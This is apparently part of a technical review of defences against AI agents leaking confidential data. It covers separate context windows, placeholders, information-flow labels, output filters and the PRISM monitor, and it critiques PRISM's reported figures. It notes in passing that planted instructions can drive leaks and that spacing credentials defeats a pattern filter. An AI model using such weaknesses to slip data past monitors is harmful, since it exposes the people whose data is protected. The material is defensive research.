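A company that sends a few harmless letters may not need a guarantee against leaks. Companies already trust clerks who occasionally send a letter to the wrong address, and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked when it had a written list of authorised users. This argument is weaker for a company that sends thousands of letters, because small risks add up and a model may repeat the same mistake in every similar letter.

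Another objection is that separating data makes agents less useful. Bhattarai and Vu aim for their design to wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions and reduce task success by less than 10%. They have not yet measured either, and the losses in usefulness that others have measured are often larger.

A guarantee that software will enforce its access rules doesn't ensure that the rules are correct. If a rule wrongly lists a supplier as a permitted reader of a personnel file, the software will let the supplier read the file every time.

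### Separate windows and less data

The simplest measure is to give each agent a new context window for each task and principal. The personnel agent reads the engineer's file in its own window and returns only "14 May". The legal and finance agents each return "yes". The supplier agent starts with the task and these three answers, then opens the supplier's file.

That file still contains five sensitive values, including a rival's quoted price. The company can apply data minimisation by changing the tool that reads the file so that it returns only the order number and the address.

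| What the supplier agent reads | Sensitive values in its window |
|---|---|
| The shared context | 20 |
| Its own window, with the whole supplier file | 5 |
| Its own window, with two fields from the file | 0 |

The supplier agent also needs a new context window for each outside firm. Otherwise, one supplier's prices could still be in its window when it writes to that supplier's competitor.

Separate context windows do little to prevent leaks if the agents still send each other long explanations. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) uses constrained decoding, in which software permits only tokens that fit a required form. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, and a choice among 365 dates can carry about 8.5 bits, while a free sentence has no such limit. But ten yes-or-no answers together can distinguish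 1,024 possibilities, so a company should also limit how many questions one agent may ask another.

Giving each agent only the data it needs works badly when nobody can predict what that will be. Suppose the contract excuses delays caused by illness. The legal agent then needs to know whether the engineer is ill, which it cannot learn from a return date. It could ask the personnel agent that one question, but this would require an extra exchange and a rule on who may have the answer. In *PiSAs*, agents with separate data shared fewer unsuitable items but also gathered fewer of the items they needed.

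A careless handoff between agents can undo this separation, so some designs use the programming language to enforce it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a main agent can run a subagent in a separate compartment. The subagent's result comes back with a label, and to read the result, the main agent must accept the label's restrictions on what it may do next.

### Placeholders

The supplier agent may have to log in to the ordering website, but the model needs only a way to refer to the password, not the password itself. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that replaces such values with placeholders.

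When a tool returns the supplier's file, FIDES compares the restrictions on each field with those on the text already in the context window. It moves any field with tighter restrictions to a separate memory and leaves a name in its place, such as "#supplier_file_0.password". The model can then write a login instruction that uses that name as the password. Trusted code looks up the value and its permitted uses, and runs the instruction only if a policy allows it.

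A model cannot copy a password it has never read, whatever the wording of the letter, the sampling temperature or the model's judgement. The permission check still matters because the code that fills in letters could insert the password if the policy allowed it.

Placeholders alone are enough only when the agent can choose its steps without seeing the values. Costa and colleagues applied this criterion to the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents in four simulated settings. Placeholders alone were enough for 47.5% of the office tasks, 19.0% of the Slack messaging tasks, 18.7% of the banking tasks and none of the travel tasks. In most of the other tasks, a model had to read something, for instance to summarise an email.

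FIDES gives this reading to a quarantined model, which has its own context window and no tools. In the delivery example, the legal agent could ask this model whether the contract allows a delay and require a yes-or-no answer. The legal agent would see only that answer, not the contract.

FIDES controls text that flows directly from a restricted source to an output, but an observer can still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If the company postpones deliveries only when its engineer is ill, a postponement letter reveals that he is ill. FIDES therefore does not meet the strict standard of noninterference. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee because noninterference would forbid almost any visible action after an agent had read restricted data.

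### Information-flow labels

Placeholders depend on a record of who may receive each value. An information-flow label provides this record and travels with the value to everything derived from it. In FIDES, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. If z is derived from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and the software may send z to a group of recipients R only if

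R ⊆ readers(z)

Every recipient must be among the permitted readers. Not every label has to be written by hand. For the AgentDojo emails, Costa and colleagues note that an email's sender and recipients can serve as its permitted readers.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, attaches similar records to values. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while a quarantined model extracts details from documents. Ordinary software runs the plan, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks that record before each tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas an agent in FIDES can choose to look at a hidden value and accept the restrictions that come with it.

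Both systems were designed mainly to defend against planted instructions, but their check on who may read the data works equally well against accidental leaks. The check is the same whether a diagnosis is being sent to a supplier by mistake or because of a planted instruction.

### Why labels block everything in a shared context

If the company puts labels on its append-only context, the label on the whole context is empty as soon as the legal agent has run, because nobody may read both the diagnosis and the settlement amount.

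The software cannot determine which parts of the context influenced a particular sentence, so the cautious rule is to give everything the model writes the label of the whole context. This prevents leaks, but it also stops the supplier agent from sending the supplier anything, even "Your order number is 4471", a number the supplier already knows.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this spread of restrictions "label creep". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for its end point, where every piece of data is labelled "everything" and the labels stop being useful.

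Dividing the context into separate windows solves most of the problem. The supplier agent can then send the order number and the address, because the supplier may read both. The new delivery date is still blocked, because it comes from the personnel file and inherits that file's label, which doesn't list the supplier as a reader. The same applies to the answers from the legal and finance agents.

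Somebody therefore has to permit a release, which security researchers call declassification. The company could write a rule that allows a return date to go to a supplier, provided it is sent as a date with no other text. FIDES can support such rules because its labels also record whether a value is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a list or free text. A person still has to judge whether the date reveals little enough to be acceptable, because the software can enforce the rule but cannot check that judgement.

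Kolluri and colleagues designed their system to ask a person to approve a particular action rather than let the agent remove confidentiality labels in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. In the example, a purchasing manager would approve sending "14 May" to this supplier, but the approval would not make the date public.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which messages influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those messages alone, so the new reply needs only those messages' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling smaller pieces of the context and using graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. A system using graded labels could release the letter if it depended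 only slightly on the diagnosis, but somebody would have to set the threshold.

*SPA* (2026) extends the labels to places where data might escape them. Its labels persist from one request to the next, so a file that an agent opened on Monday is still restricted on Tuesday. A quarantined model's summary keeps the restrictions of everything the model read. SPA also checks what it displays, which would stop a purchasing clerk from seeing the diagnosis. FIDES, by contrast, treats a reply to the user as harmless by default and checks only the use of tools.

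### How the layout affects the labels

Gregory and colleagues simulated label creep without using a language model. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, distributed the calls among several agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data stayed restricted for the rest of the task. The researchers counted the tool calls made by restricted agents, since a strict policy might block any of them.

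Layouts in which agents passed data through intermediaries had more restricted calls than a layout with only the direct links the task needed. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the difference was about five percentage points for a star, in which a central coordinator relays messages, about four for a hierarchy and about three for a ring. An intermediary picks up the restrictions of everything it relays, so if the company uses a coordinating agent, that agent will soon be subject to the restrictions of all four departments.

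Using more agents also reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. The company's single personnel agent is a good arrangement by this standard. But direct links become harder to monitor as agents are added. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. No layout eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need controlled release.

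The simulation counts restricted steps, not failed tasks, and real agents may route their work differently. It also covers systems that one operator controls. Reid and colleagues point out that controls are no longer within a single organisation's reach once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. Once the supplier's agent receives the letter, the company's labels no longer limit who reads it.

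### What labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent that puts everything into one labelled context.

| Setting | No checks | One labelled context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
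| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks reduced completion from 84% to 42% with one labelled context and to 50% with FIDES. In the travel setting, FIDES did worse than the single labelled context because the policy allowed many of the tools anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble using placeholders. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. How much labels reduce completion therefore depends partly on how well the model works with them, and current models may do much better.

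This test hid data because it was untrusted rather than confidential. It is evidence of how placeholders and restrictions affect an agent's work, but not of the drawbacks of separating four departments' data.

Accounts of how much CaMeL reduces task performance also differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, while Kolluri and colleagues estimate that such systems, including CaMeL, reduce performance by up to 30%. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts every blocked action as a failure. In practice, an agent can ask a person to approve the action, and many unprotected agents already ask for approval before doing anything important.

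Labels can reduce the number of approvals, because a person has to review only the actions that the software cannot clear. A basic label system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels, without completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues then built an agent that takes the rules into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human help. With labels, a manager at the company might still have to approve a few dates each week.

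### A model as the final check

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that combines labels with a model's judgement. FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner. A program outside the agent's context intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the agent has detected a privacy problem. When the decision depends on meaning, the program calls a separate model to compare the protected records with the proposed text. That model does not see the agent's conversation, so nothing in the conversation can influence it.

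In tests where another party tried to obtain private data, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best instruction-based defence, which makes it a promising compromise. Comparing meaning can also catch "a serious cardiac event", which a search for "heart attack" would miss. FlowSeal guarantees that a check will take place, but the final check relies on a model's judgement, which may be wrong.

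### Dividing the check among several agents

Adding agents can reduce leakage if some of them are assigned to remove secrets. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues split the writing of a meeting summary into stages. In the three-agent version, an extractor lists what happened at the meeting, a checker sorts the items into public and private, and an executor writes the summary. In the two-agent version, the extractor also does the sorting. The test uses the setting from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, where the summary must leave out a secret but include a public fact such as a deadline.

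The agent that sorts the items can either mark the private ones or pass on only the public ones. In every row of the table, the executor could also read the original transcript.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o: leaks | GPT-4o: public facts omitted | Llama 3.1 70B: leaks | Llama 3.1 70B: public facts omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
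| Two agents, private items marked | 7.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Three agents, private items marked | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| Two agents, public items only | 11.0% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three agents, public items only | 15.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Every arrangement with several agents leaked less than a single agent without step-by-step reasoning. With the best arrangement for each model, leaks fell from 23.0% to 5.0% for GPT-4o and from 29.5% to 3.0% for Llama. But adding a third agent did not always help, and it raised Llama's leak rate from 15.0% to 24.0% when the checker marked private items. Some differences for GPT-4o are within the margin of error, which reached about seven percentage points.

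A single agent that reasoned through the same steps leaked least with GPT-4o and did as well as the best team with Llama, but it omitted more public facts, especially with GPT-4o. So the extra agents seem to help mainly by preserving useful information while removing secrets. Much of the reduction in leaks may come from requiring a model to sort the facts before it writes.

Li and colleagues also withheld the transcript from the agents after the extractor. With two Llama agents and only public items passed on, leaks fell to 0.5%, but the summaries omitted 47.0% of the public facts. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement still leaked in 12.0% of cases. The executor had never read the transcript, so the extractor must have passed on the secret as a public fact. A separate window for the supplier agent would also fail if the personnel agent classified the diagnosis as part of the common state.

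The approach also worked well on PrivacyLens, a test in which agents write emails and other messages. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it raised the share of actions that preserved privacy by 15 to 19 percentage points, while helpfulness fell only slightly. However, it requires extra computation and new rules about what is private for each field of work.

### Instructions and filters

Some secrets have to be in the context window. An agent negotiating the price of parts needs the company's actual price limit to decide whether to accept an offer, so a placeholder would not work. The company then has to rely on the model not to reveal the limit, or on a check of the model's output.

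Instructions are the easiest measure to add. In the PRISM test, four small models leaked secrets in 71.2% of tasks without a defence and in 49.3% when instructed to protect secrets. The instruction helped less with routine requests, where 52.2% of tasks still leaked, than with open attempts to obtain credentials, where 41.2% did. This is probably because an explicit request for a password reminds the model of the rule, while an ordinary request to review a file does not. In AgentLeak, most leaks between agents continued despite instructions. Some models also reveal more about a secret through its absence from their output when the instruction is more forceful.

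A filter checks the text after the model has written it. Tapwal and colleagues tested several filters on the same tasks. Data still leaked in 65.8% of tasks with Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for personal data, and in 64.2% with TruffleHog, which looks for keys and passwords. A scanner called detect-secrets reduced the rate to 43.3%. Span Tagger, a trained model that labels suspicious stretches of text, had the lowest rate, at 15.0%.

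A harmless change in formatting can easily defeat a filter that depends on a pattern. In a separate test, detect-secrets found 98.6% of credentials in their original form but only 4.1% when they had a space after every four characters, which is how people often write bank account numbers. A diagnosis has no fixed pattern, and most of the leaks that AgentLeak examined were rewordings.

Another language model could judge the finished text, but the PRISM test provides little evidence of how well this works. The judge and a simple rule-based filter have identical results on every overall measure and at every level of pressure. Such different methods are unlikely to match this closely, so the figures given for the judge may actually be the filter's.

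### PRISM and its entropy theorem

PRISM checks the text while the model is writing it. For each token, it calculates 16 features, such as whether the text looks like a key, how uncertain the model is, and whether the agent has used a tool. It combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = σ(w·f + b)

Here f is the list of features, w holds the weight of each one, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to the score's range. If the score is below 0.30, the token passes. From 0.30 up to 0.60, PRISM masks the token, and at 0.60 or above it stops the model. Every agent has its own monitor, so PRISM can stop a secret before it enters the shared context, which a filter on the final answer cannot do.

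The theory behind PRISM concerns entropy. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token v the probability p(v), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Suppose the model is copying a secret and gives the next correct token a probability of at least q, where q is greater than 1/V. Tapwal and colleagues prove that

H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1)

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The entropy is greatest when the correct token has a probability of exactly q and all the others share the rest equally. The right-hand side is the entropy in that case.

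To put this on a scale from 0 to 1, we divide by log V, the highest possible entropy. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and q = 0.9, the bound is

(0.325 + 0.1 × 10.373) / 10.373 ≈ 0.131

For q = 0.8, it is

(0.500 + 0.2 × 10.373) / 10.373 ≈ 0.248

The paper prints 0.153 and 0.254, which do not follow from its own formula. The errors are small and do not affect the theorem.

The theorem shows that reliable copying requires low entropy, but entropy can also be low without reliable copying. The theorem therefore doesn't support Tapwal and colleagues' inference, from a low average entropy, that the models were reproducing credentials with more than 90% fidelity. For example, if three words are equally likely and all others are impossible, the entropy is log 3 / log 32,000, or about 0.106. This is below the bound for q = 0.9, although no word has a probability above one third.

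Ordinary text is often predictable too. In the data used to develop PRISM, outputs with a leak had an average entropy of 0.094, and clean outputs averaged 0.183. The clean average is below the bound for q = 0.8, which the paper presents as the point where PRISM intervenes. Entropy also falls when the supplier agent correctly copies the order number, so the detector cannot use entropy to determine whether the supplier is allowed to have that number.

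The signal also takes time to appear. In the paper's example, the model copies a credential from about the 16th token to the 30th, and the model's entropy falls below the q = 0.8 line at about the 20th. That leaves time to stop the output before a long password is complete, but a three-token diagnosis would already have been written. A paraphrase might never produce a clear drop.

PRISM uses other signals besides entropy, and they seem to matter more. A version that used only features of the visible text leaked in 1.4% of tasks, while one that relied mainly on the model's probabilities leaked in at least 5.3%. Each was tested on a different set of 200 tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result is encouraging for companies whose model provider does not reveal token probabilities.

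### What the PRISM results show

With all its features enabled, PRISM had no leaks in 2,000 tasks, yet the paper reports a recall of only 0.712. Recall normally means the share of real cases a detector catches, so a detector that stopped every leak should have a recall of 1.

The reported recall equals the share of tasks that leaked without a defence, 71.2%. For eight of the nine defences, it matches that share minus the defence's own leak rate. The table's third column gives this difference, and the fourth divides it by 71.2% to give the share of leaking tasks that each defence fixed.

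| Defence | Tasks that leaked | Reduction, as a share of all tasks | Reduction, as a share of leaking tasks | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | – | – |
| Instructions | 49.3% | 21.9% | 30.8% | 28.0% |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 27.9% | 39.2% | 27.9% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 19.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% | 52.0% |
| Span Tagger | 15.0% | 56.2% | 78.9% | 56.2% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 71.2% | 100% | 71.2% |

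The most likely explanation is that Tapwal and colleagues divided by all the tasks instead of only the leaking ones. If so, PRISM's recall was higher than reported.

The paper explains the figure inconsistently. One appendix attributes it to leaks that PRISM missed during writing but a later check caught, while another reports that the later check caught no additional leaks. A third says that recall is measured per suspicious passage and the leak rate per task.

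The usefulness figures are a more serious problem. The paper reports that 89.3% of outputs passed through PRISM unmodified. But 71.2% of tasks leaked without a defence, and PRISM had to change the outcome of every one, so at most 28.8% could have passed unchanged. The paper also puts 67.9% of outputs in the range where PRISM stops the model. That range includes about 31% of the clean tasks, yet the paper reports no false alarms.

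PRISM may have reached zero leaks partly by stopping tasks early. In 18 of the 25 cases that the paper traces, it first reacted to the planner, which only divides up the work and never retrieved a secret. Tapwal and colleagues regard this as an early warning of risky intentions, but it also means that PRISM often stopped the process before any agent had opened a file. The paper does not measure how many of those tasks the agents could still complete.
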